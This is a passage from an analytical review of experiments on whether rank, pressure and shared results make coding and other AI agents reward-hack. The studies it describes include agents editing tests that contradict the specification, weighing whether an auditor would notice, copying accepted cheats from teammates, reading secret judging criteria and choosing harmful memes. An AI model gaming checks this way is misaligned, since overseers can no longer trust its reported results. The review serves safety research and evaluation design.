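The model could recite the rules but often could not apply them. Such a model might choose Unsafe when it is behind without having worked out that it is behind, or without understanding that only the winner risks a setback. Its choices would still look strategic in a table showing how often it chose Unsafe at each rank.

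The model's behaviour also depended on labels that did not affect the rules. When the experimenters replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story told around the game affected the model's choices if P meant Safe, but not if Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for these versions, so the experimenters treat the result as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt rather than evidence of strategy.

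The seven main models did not take the same test, and the larger ones probably track the game better. But the two small models whose rates by rank appear above may not track it well. Whether a model understands its position matters for any message about rank. "You are in seventh place out of eight" is easy to understand, but a model given a list of eight test scores has to work out its own position.

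### Criticism and threats in coding tasks

Research on pressure offers more evidence about cheating but less about rank. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used theories of crime to predict when coding agents would cheat. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification required the agent to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test rejected a palindrome because it contained them.

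The prompt instructed the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, but it also made passing all the tests the condition for acceptance. No honest solution could meet that condition. Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test.

Five models each worked on every task under three levels of pressure, with and without a note that a human auditor would review all file changes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The rates for these three models varied with the type of pressure.

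| Pressure in the prompt | Runs with cheating, three models that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

Each row covers 120 runs, and the rise from 68% to 86% after criticism is too large to be obviously due to chance. But Ozer and Nti had planned to test criticism and the shutdown threat together, and that combined effect was no longer significant once they corrected for testing four hypotheses (p = 0.046 before correction, 0.093 after). They separated the two only in a later, exploratory analysis, without correcting for multiple tests. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but it does not yet establish that criticism makes models cheat.

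If the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. Ozer and Nti suggest that criticism looks like an ordinary work situation, while a model may recognise a shutdown threat as part of an evaluation. A simpler possibility is that, because the prompt defines acceptance as passing every test, an agent told that its earlier work was not good enough to be accepted may conclude that the tests matter more than the specification.

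Repeated failure is different from a low rank. An agent can fail several times and still lead if its rivals fail more often, and it can come last with a solution that meets every requirement. In the example of eight attempts at a date bug, the agent that fixed the bug succeeded but still ranked behind the one that edited the tests. These results therefore don't settle whether telling an agent "you are in last place" would cause more or less cheating than criticising its work.

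### Clear instructions mattered more than pressure

In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti added one instruction to the prompt, telling the agent to leave a test failing if it contradicted the specification and to explain the conflict in its report. They ran 280 episodes with seven models, including five that had cheated in the original set-up. None of the models cheated, whether or not the prompt described repeated failure.

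The agents could act honestly when it was clear which instruction took priority, so the earlier rates of "cheating" partly reflect how each model resolved an ambiguous request. But in 97% of all cheating runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether someone would notice. Kimi K3, one of two models added after the planned experiment, explained the conflict clearly to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the other, cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained the conflict clearly.

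Developers who rank parallel agents should probably tell them what to do when the score and the task disagree. That instruction removed the effect of criticism in this experiment, and it might also remove the effect of a low rank. However, the tasks were small and the contradictions were easy to find. In a large project, a developer cannot list every conflict in advance.

The note about a human auditor reduced cheating less reliably. It lowered the rate from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with the note as without it, although it made both more likely to reason about detection. In one run, Qwen edited the faulty test and reasoned that an auditor would understand why.

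### Why asking a model is not enough

Ozer and Nti's results suggest that asking a model what it would do in last place, though easier than testing it, would reveal little about how it would act. They gave each of seven models 200 written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut, yet they cheated in 86% and 69% of their coding runs. Across models and levels of pressure, choices in the dilemmas had almost no relation to behavior in the tasks.

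When prompted to imagine human impulses, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. But in the coding tasks, the same kind of threat had no visible effect on the three models that cheated.

Another of their experiments points to a problem with messages that arrive partway through a task. The models chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, which measures impatience as a discount rate. A sentence about being under pressure raised this rate by a factor of 2.8 at the start of a new conversation and by a factor of 12.6 after an earlier set of answers. Ozer and Nti conclude that much of the effect came from the conversation, because a model may read a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

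Agents also tend to learn of a low rank in the middle of a run. If an agent changes its approach after being told it is seventh of eight, it might be reacting to its rank, or it might take any new message as a sign that its current approach is wrong. In the second case, an agent told it was first might change its approach too.

### What an elimination rule does

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to competitive selection. Its agents act as investors in internet memes. In each round, an agent reads about a real event, chooses one of several memes and posts it to an online community, where it earns points called karma. Some memes are harmful, for instance those that contain slurs, mock a disability or present a false claim as fact. A harmful meme often has the highest possible reward, but moderators remove it 30% of the time.

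The harmful meme is therefore a gamble as well as an ethical violation. According to Sakib and colleagues, in every event it is worth less on average than the best alternative, but it can be worth more when it succeeds. An agent far below a target might choose it for the same reason that a trailing contestant takes a long shot.

In the main experiment, each of ten models played alone under normal conditions and under "desperation". Under desperation, the models had a higher karma target and faced elimination if they missed it, and their prompt described a history of losing that was their own fault. All ten chose harmful memes more often under desperation, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues added the elements of desperation one at a time for three models. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful choices from normal conditions.

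| Elements in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 | +9.3 |
| Target and elimination | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 | +29.3 |
| Target, elimination and losing history | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +14.4 |
| All of these and blame | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +17.6 |

The elimination rule had the largest effect, and the paper identifies it as the main driver of the harmful choices. The losing history, the element most like telling a model it is behind, did not increase harmful choices in any of the three models. If agents gambled to catch up, one would expect a losing history to increase them.

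These comparisons are noisy, though. The full desperation prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate by 6.7 points here but by 21.7 points in the main experiment. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 34.6 and 18.7. The same comparison can evidently vary by 15 points between runs, so the table does not show that a losing history makes a model more careful. The jump after the elimination rule is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

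The timing of the harmful choices also suggests that the rule mattered more than the agents' actual position. Desperate agents adopted the riskier strategy at the start, before they had lost anything, and for almost every model the rate of harmful choices showed no clear trend over the rounds.

In another version, the model advised a client who faced the same pressure, so the model's own survival was not at stake. Harmful choices rose by a further 9.1 points on average in the three models tested, so a simple self-preservation motive does not explain the results. The models may have responded to the importance of the target, whoever had to meet it.

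A fixed elimination threshold differs from a rank because every agent can meet it, or none can, and one agent's success doesn't make another's harder. If a developer told eight coding agents that she would stop the lowest scorer after an hour, whether each agent continued would depend on the other seven agents' scores. The meme experiment gives some reason to expect more risk-taking under such a rule, but it did not test one.

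### Rank in the meme tournament

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which ten models competed at once and could see each other's karma. The three models that made harmful choices least often (22% to 23% of rounds) took the top three places, and the two that made them most often (88% and 92%) finished last.

This does not show that being last leads to harmful choices. The experimenters had set the rewards so that harmful memes earned less on average, so an agent that kept choosing them would be expected to fall behind. Nine of the ten would have earned more if each of their harmful choices had earned the average of their good ones. The outcome is also not evidence that cheating loses in general, and the edited tests in the date-bug example are a counterexample.

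The paper reports that agents made harmful choices in 37.2% of the rounds in which they were above the median karma and 37.8% of the rounds in which they were below it, which would mean that current standing made no difference. This would be the most direct evidence on rank from any of these experiments, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The ten agents' harmful choices average 46%, well above both numbers. The five that finished in the lower half average 63%, against 29% for the upper half, so one would expect a large gap between the two groups of rounds even if agents did not react to rank. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is weak evidence.

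Recent losses were more clearly associated with behaviour. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time in the round after moderators removed their post, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. A small part of this gap arises because the models that choose harmful memes most often also lose the most posts. If each model chose harmful memes at its own average rate whether or not it had just lost a post, the rates would be about 50% and 45%.

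The rest could be agents trying to recover the loss, as a contestant who is behind might. It could also arise because some stretches of the game offered more tempting harmful memes than others. Having a post removed also doesn't necessarily mean an agent is behind, since an agent with a large lead can lose a post and stay in first place.

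## When parallel agents share results or build on earlier winners

Agents that can read each other's work can copy a hack, so it may spread from one agent to the whole group. In experiments with a shared record of results, agents that seldom cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass. Repeatedly copying the winners can also lower quality when no agent has access to the selection rule. In these experiments, agents saw what had worked for others but were never told that they were behind.

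### One discovery, many copies

Suppose again that 5% of independent attempts at the date bug edit the tests, and that the developer runs eight agents. About a third of such groups will contain a hack, usually just one. She then shows each group's work to eight new agents, which try the same bug. If four in five agents copy a hack when they see one, hacks make up 30% of the second round's attempts instead of 5%. Most of these hacks come from the groups that saw one, which average 6.4 hacks in eight attempts, compared with 0.4 in the other groups.

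The independent-sample formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, no longer describes such a group, although it still predicts how often the winner is a hack if the hack always ranks first. The top scorer of the second round is then a hack 56% of the time, the same as for 16 independent attempts. The lower ranks change more. A developer who spots and rejects the hack would normally find honest work in second place, but in a group that copied a hack, she has 1.6 honest attempts left on average, and one time in six she has none.

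### A faulty test and a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily real models copy. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or treating test inputs as special cases, and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write ABORT and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

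In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code was labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labeled "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

When teams worked for three rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents' own teammates produced the record they saw, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads the next to cheat too. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this bias. The table gives the results for gpt-5.6-luna.

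| Change to what the agent saw | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat instead of none | 44% | 96% |
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Added a note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Six honest teammates whose code failed, instead of an empty record | 0% | 14% |

The line about the audit also said that the cheater "was penalized", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reversal from that of the threat of punishment. Two-thirds of agents cheated despite both.

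Seeing a first accepted cheat also affected other models. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without one and 86% with one, and gpt-5.6-terra in 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing that the system tolerates cheating. It may also show how to cheat, by providing working code that passes a test no correct solution can pass.

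Results from several of the experiments help to separate the two.

| | No cheat in the record | A cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Acceptance explained or shown | 44% | 96% |

Both explanations appear to matter, though the comparison is rough because the cells come from different experiments and the agents in the 44% cell worked alone. The 44% is the best evidence for permission, because those agents saw no cheat, only a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. That sentence states the selection rule, so the result is also a clear case of an information effect, though the information is about the rule and not the agent's rank.

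The 64% figure suggests that an example is enough without any sign of approval, but a teammate's example may itself imply that cheating is normal. Two other results suggest more specifically that agents learn how to cheat from the example. Agents copied cheats that real agents had written in 48 of 84 cases and cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84, although the record accepted both. Permission alone wouldn't explain that difference. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

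Neither explanation covers the last row of the first table, where agents saw six honest failures and no cheat, and so learned only that honest work doesn't pass. The result comes from a single problem, but it matters for the question of rank because an agent whose six teammates have all failed is not behind anyone. An agent that cheats after hearing that it is in last place may likewise be reacting to a failed approach rather than its rank.

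The record also showed only what had been accepted, without ranking it, so Vaid's agents had no winner to beat. The experiments therefore show how cheating spreads when agents can see what counts as success, but not what competition for first place would add.

### Warnings and new tasks

Honest agents could slow the spread by warning teammates before a cheat was labeled "accepted". After a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade cheating, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one labeled "accepted" in the record. A similar warning had no effect when it appeared as a note in the record. Because most agents copied an accepted cheat despite the chat warning, developers should delay the label until code has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

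Cheating carried over to new work within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

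### Whether a hack spreads or fades

A hack that agents can copy need not take over. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* derives a condition for growth when each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests:

1. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions. If x is small, an agent sees a hack with probability of about k·x.
2. An agent that sees one hack produces a hack of its own with probability θ₁, so about k·x·θ₁ of the new attempts are hacks.
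3. Agents that see no hack pass honestly with probability u₀. The share of hacks among the new passing submissions is therefore about k·x·θ₁/u₀.

Each round multiplies the share by

R = k·θ₁/u₀,

so a rare hack spreads if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose that agents read five submissions and copy a lone hack 10% of the time. If honest work passes 80% of the time, R is 0.6 and the hack dies out. If honest work passes only 25% of the time, R is 2 and the hack's share doubles each round at first. The agents are no more willing to cheat in the second case. Most honest attempts fail there, and the selection step discards them.

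The paper's experiments broadly agree. They began with submissions from a small model that had learned to hack during training, then passed work along a chain of other agents. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on tasks that the copying model solved at most half the time on its own, hacking persisted in several chains after the original hacker had left, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Comments justifying the hack also became more frequent and more persuasive along those chains.

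Cheating also varied between tasks in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The two studies differ on which models copy more. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from one source in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time. Vaid found more copying among OpenAI's models than in Claude Opus 5.5. The studies used different model versions and different tasks, and no honest solution could pass Vaid's tasks. A model that rarely copies overall may also copy more often under certain conditions. When GPT-5.5's first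 attempt had failed and it could revise its code, it produced a hack in 15% of cases after seeing three examples and in 25% after seeing ten.

Combining answers is safer than copying them if someone reads the code. In the same paper, a further agent wrote a final solution from the work of one hacking agent and three clean agents. Almost no final solution contained a hack when at least one clean solution had passed. Hacks survived mainly when only the hacking agent's submission had passed.

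### When winners seed the next round

Selection can also act on the instructions that agents start from. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved the same arithmetic problems. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt with variations.

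One market fined agents for wrong answers, while the other paid them 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged them one unit for each token (a fragment of text) they wrote. A third condition removed and copied agents at random to show how much the prompts would drift without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
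| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and were never told how the market paid them, so they could not have planned to cut corners. A typical first-round agent in the token market lost 209 units per round and would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents whose prompts discouraged written working survived longer, and the market copied those prompts. By the end, the prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because the model needs written working to multiply five-digit numbers reliably.

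The random-replacement condition makes the conclusion about accuracy convincing. Without selection, rewriting the prompts tended to make answers longer and more accurate, though neither change was statistically significant, so selection in the token market had to overcome any such drift. Selection also left little variety, with every final prompt descending from a single founder in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the random-replacement runs.

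Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call this reward hacking, because no agent had a stated reward to exploit. But a quick wrong answer scores well through a flaw in the payment rule, which fits the usual definition whether or not the agent knows the rule. The model's weights stay fixed, as in selection, but a single agent from the last round behaves differently from one in the first, as it might after training. A developer who repeatedly copies the prompts of her best-scoring agents could therefore end up with agents that hack, without any training. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and it did not measure risk-taking.

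### Training on the audience's favourite

The same pressure can act on a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

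With that variant, the trained models beat the originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. Another AI model checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages with harmful content, before → after | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
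| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same rate fell for Llama. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first number comes from training Llama and the second from training Qwen.

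It is less certain that picking winners caused the increases. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from further training on the model's own text. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its win rate barely changed, which fits that possibility. Training on a randomly chosen version instead of the winner would show whether selection was the cause, as random replacement did in the simulated market.

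### Rivals or a team

Whether agents gain by helping each other depends on how the developer divides the reward. Suppose one of five agents has a 20% chance of solving its own task, but could give up its run to raise each teammate's chance by ten percentage points.

| The agent's reward | Expected change if it gives up its run |
|---|---|
| Its own result | −0.2 |
| Its own result minus the others' average | −0.3 |
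| The sum of all five results | +0.2 |

The second rule makes the agents rivals, as in the zero-sum result for GRPO with group-dependent rewards, so an agent that finds a hack has a reason to hide it. The third rule makes the agents a team, which gives them a reason to share hacks.

Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that some OpenAI agents in a July 2026 incident risked or gave up their own runs to get information for the group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). We would not expect this if the agents were only competing with each other.

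The online essay *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that training on a summed reward taught the agents to do this. The essay says OpenAI has confirmed that it trains systems of several communicating agents, but that doesn't establish how it divides their reward. A commenter on the essay offers a simpler explanation, that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings, including those from other agents.

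Another essay, *Liquid intelligence*, doubts the summed-reward explanation. In its author's informal test, which used a game about contributing to a common fund, a model from the incident cooperated with copies of itself in almost the same way as the much older GPT-4.1-nano did. The essay suggests instead that models don't firmly distinguish themselves from other agents. One small test with a simple game can't rule out special training, and none of these explanations has strong evidence.

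A team reward does not prevent hacking, since the whole team can benefit from fooling the scorer. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park trained teams of three agents on coding problems. A weaker model read their discussion and code and set the reward without seeing the test results. Park measured how far this reward exceeded the true pass rate on 50 new problems.

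| How the team divided the reward | Excess reward | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent receives the team's full score | 0.25 | 50% |
| The scorer grades each agent separately | 0.25 | 48% |
| Each agent receives credit for its effect on the score | 0.03 | 60% |

For the third rule, Park replaced one agent's contribution with a new sample and credited the agent with the difference in the score. Shared and separate rewards led to equal overrating, so sharing rewards mattered less than tying each agent's credit to what it had changed. The result held on average over five training runs per rule, but only one pair of small models was tested. The third rule still relies on the weak scorer, so an agent whose contribution alone inflated the score would receive full credit for the increase.

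## How to measure the effect of rank

Comparing low-ranked samples with high-ranked ones cannot show whether rank changes behaviour, because risky attempts end up at both ends of a ranking by chance, and hard tasks cause both poor scores and cheating. Each of the three effects needs its own experiment. A researcher can estimate the selection effect from one pool of labelled samples, the training effect from matched models, and the information effect by randomizing what she tells an agent about its rank. All three estimates depend on how she labels hacks, and they need many samples. Detecting an increase in the hacking rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 samples per condition.

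### Risky samples collect at both ends

Risky samples can be concentrated at both ends of a ranking even if no sample responds to its rank. Suppose that half of a large set of samples are safe, with normally distributed scores that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The other half are risky, and their scores are also normally distributed with a mean of 0, but have a variance of 4. About 86% of the samples in each of the top and bottom tenths of the ranking are then risky, compared with a third of those in the middle fifth.

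A researcher who compared the bottom tenth with the middle would wrongly conclude that being behind leads to risk-taking. Comparing the bottom tenth with the top tenth reveals the mistake here, but only because the risky and safe samples have the same average score. If the risky samples' average were −0.5, they would make up 94% of the bottom tenth and 73% of the top tenth. So a difference between the top and bottom tenths isn't evidence of a response to rank either.

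Rank also tends to separate successful hacks from failed ones, because a successful hack raises the score and a failed one often lowers it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR looked for hacks in runs of o3, an OpenAI model, on research-engineering tasks. METR first inspected only runs with unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks, and found far more, because many attempts to hack had failed. Someone who read only the high-scoring runs would have concluded that only high-ranked samples cheat.

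### Hard tasks cause both low scores and cheating

In a made-up example, agents score about 80 on easy tasks and cheat in 1% of runs, and they score about 40 on hard tasks and cheat in 20%. If a researcher ranks all the runs together, the lower half cheats 20 times as often as the upper half, even if rank and cheating are unrelated within every task.

In practice, models do seem to cheat more when tasks are harder. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven coding agents to build programs that predict values in tables of artificial data. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. The agents took the shortcut in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data and in 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data made the genuine pattern easier to learn. On one of the three tasks, however, the rate did not fall. In *Reward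 Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) likewise reports that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

Comparing runs only within the same task removes the differences between tasks, but the runs themselves still differ. One agent can get stuck where another finds the bug at once, and stuck agents seem to go looking for leaked answers, judging by Gui's logs.

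### Selection effect: label one pool of samples

To measure the selection effect, a researcher doesn't have to run best-of-n separately for each n. She can draw N samples for a prompt once, label every one as a hack or not, and sort them by score from lowest to highest. The share of hacks that best-of-n would deliver is then the weighted average of the labels, where the i-th lowest sample has the weight

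C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The pool has C(N, n) possible groups of n samples. Sample i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) groups. The formula therefore gives the average result over all possible groups.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest sample wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the highest wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If one of the four samples is a hack, its rank determines the estimates.

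| Position of the hack | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Second highest | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Third highest | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The column for n = 1 gives the base rate, so the selection effect is the difference between each other column and that one. The same weights work for true reward or any other label. Tied samples should each get the average of the weights for the tied positions.

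The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy when n is close to N. At n = N it depends on a single sample, so for one prompt it is always 0% or 100%. A researcher should draw several times more samples than the largest n of interest and average over many prompts. If hacks are spread evenly through the ranking, 100 labelled samples estimate the hack rate of best-of-16 about as precisely as 11 separate rounds of 16 samples would, even though 100 samples are enough for only six such rounds.

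The method assumes that a sample's score doesn't depend on which other samples are in the group. A judge that compares answers directly may break this assumption, and the researcher would then have to rerun the judge on actual groups.

### Training effect: compare matched models

To measure the training effect, the researcher trains copies of one model on the same prompts with the same scorer, changing only how scores are turned into updates. One copy learns from absolute rewards. Dr. GRPO can be used for this copy because, on average, it pushes the model in the same direction as raw scores. Other copies learn from rewards divided by the group's spread, or from ranks. She then draws single samples from each copy on new prompts, with no ranking or mention of a contest, and compares the base rates of hacks and gambles. She also tests the model from before this training to see whether training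 raised those rates.

The models must also be matched on how much training has changed them. GOPO, which trains on ranks, makes larger updates than GRPO at the same settings, so its model might hack more after 200 steps only because it has changed more. Comparing the models both at equal numbers of steps and at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of larger updates.

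Thaman's benchmark compares two models that are too loosely matched to isolate the effect of rank. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly from example answers. Thaman calls this a controlled observational comparison, because everything after the initial training differed. It is good evidence that later training can affect cheating a lot, but it can't show whether group-relative rewards were responsible, because it doesn't include a model trained like R1-Zero but with absolute rewards.

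The number of training runs matters more than the number of samples. Ten thousand samples from one pair of models would measure the difference between those two models precisely, but training again from another random start might produce a different pair. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, ten runs had identical settings, yet some finished above the starting hack rate and others below it.

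### Information effect: randomize the reported rank

To measure the information effect, the researcher has to change an agent's reported rank without changing anything else about its situation. She can do this by copying a half-finished run:

1. Stop an agent partway through a task, before it has cheated, and save its files and conversation.
2. Make several copies of the saved run.
3. Send each copy a different message, choosing at random which copy gets which.
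4. Let every copy finish, and count only what it does after the message.

Every copy has the same task, the same partial work and the same difficulties, so being stuck cannot explain a difference between them. Suitable messages for the date bug would be:

| Message | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Your work has been saved." | Shows the effect of an interruption |
| "Your code passes 34 of 40 tests." | Gives feedback without rank |
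| The same, plus "You are second of eight." | Adds a high rank |
| The same, plus "You are seventh of eight." | Adds a low rank |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of being behind. Most experiments on pressure lack the control in the second row. If agents in that row cheat as often as those in seventh place, then learning that six tests still fail explains the cheating, and rank has no additional effect.

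The researcher can vary the reported rank without lying by choosing which stored runs to compare against. A run with 34 passes, for example, is second against one set of seven stored runs and seventh against another. She should also vary the selection rule, telling some agents that only the best run will be kept and others that all will be used, because contest theory predicts an effect of rank mainly when only the best is kept. She should also ask a separate copy where it stands, because one small model in the simulated race to develop AI often couldn't work out the current state of the race.

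*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) comes close to a test of this kind, though it wasn't intended as one. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents difficult tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, an agent draws a picture for a competition against other AIs and can submit to a leaderboard as often as it likes. Every valid drawing ranks sixth, behind five invented opponents. The agent can also find the path to the secret judging criteria, and reading them counts as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never read them, Claude Fable 5.1 read them in 90% of runs, and Grok 4.7 read them in every run.

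Every agent was in last place throughout, so these rates don't measure the effect of a better rank. A version that reported different places would allow that comparison. Reporting first place would be a poor choice, because an agent that believes it has already won may stop working and then cheat less only because it does less. Comparing second place with sixth would be fairer.

A result should also hold across several phrasings of "you are seventh", because changing one sentence can greatly change a model's behavior. In a chess task where agents could reach a chess engine, Phan and colleagues replaced a sentence about beating the best chess algorithms with one about playing "other players". The share of runs in which the agent consulted the engine, which the scoring counted as cheating, fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, in 20 runs each.

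### How to decide what counts as a hack

All three designs need a label for each sample, and every way of labelling makes its own mistakes.

**Planted shortcuts** give a clear definition of reward hacking, because the researcher knows what the cheat looks like. Thaman's program searches the record of the agent's actions for specific acts. In one task, the agent is supposed to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. An o3 agent instead found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two commands. The program labels any read of the folder containing that file as an exploit, whether or not the final answer is right.

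Planting opportunities to cheat misses every cheat that nobody planned for. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the example of an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. An agent may also suspect that an opportunity was planted. In CheatBench, agents that voiced this suspicion cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. These figures don't rule out an effect of suspicion, because an agent has to find a planted opportunity before it can suspect it or use it.

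Using a planted shortcut may not be cheating. In BaitBench's first task, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can predict a user's value by averaging that user's earlier values. Many human analysts would do the same if they expected to see the same users again. Prasad and colleagues count it as a hack because it fails on new users. That label is more convincing in the half of the runs where the prompt warned against this kind of overlap. The overall hacking rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

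**Held-out tests** check whether a run scores as well on data the agent never saw. In BaitBench's two number-prediction tasks, the median error rose by 1.005 on hidden data for runs labelled as hacks and by 0.012 for the others. But 72% of the runs labelled honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, so the researcher has to decide how large a gap counts as a hack. A held-out test also misses failed hacks, because they didn't raise the score. Failed hacks tend to rank low, so missing them would make low-ranked samples look more honest than they are.

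**Model judges** can process thousands of logs, including those of failed attempts. The labels from two judges made by different companies matched on 93.6% of BaitBench runs. They matched much less often on the task where the correct answers were coin flips and no honest program could beat 50%. There, one judge labelled 11.7% of runs as hacks and the other 21.0%. Both judges came from model families that were also being tested, but Prasad and colleagues found no significant favouritism, and a third judge from an outside family gave a similar overall rate. The judges were also given the hidden-test scores, so their labels are not an independent check on the held-out method.

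Even a good judge is unreliable when hacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. At a true hack rate of 1%, it flags 2.9% of runs, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the flagged share rises only to 3.8%, an increase of about 30%.

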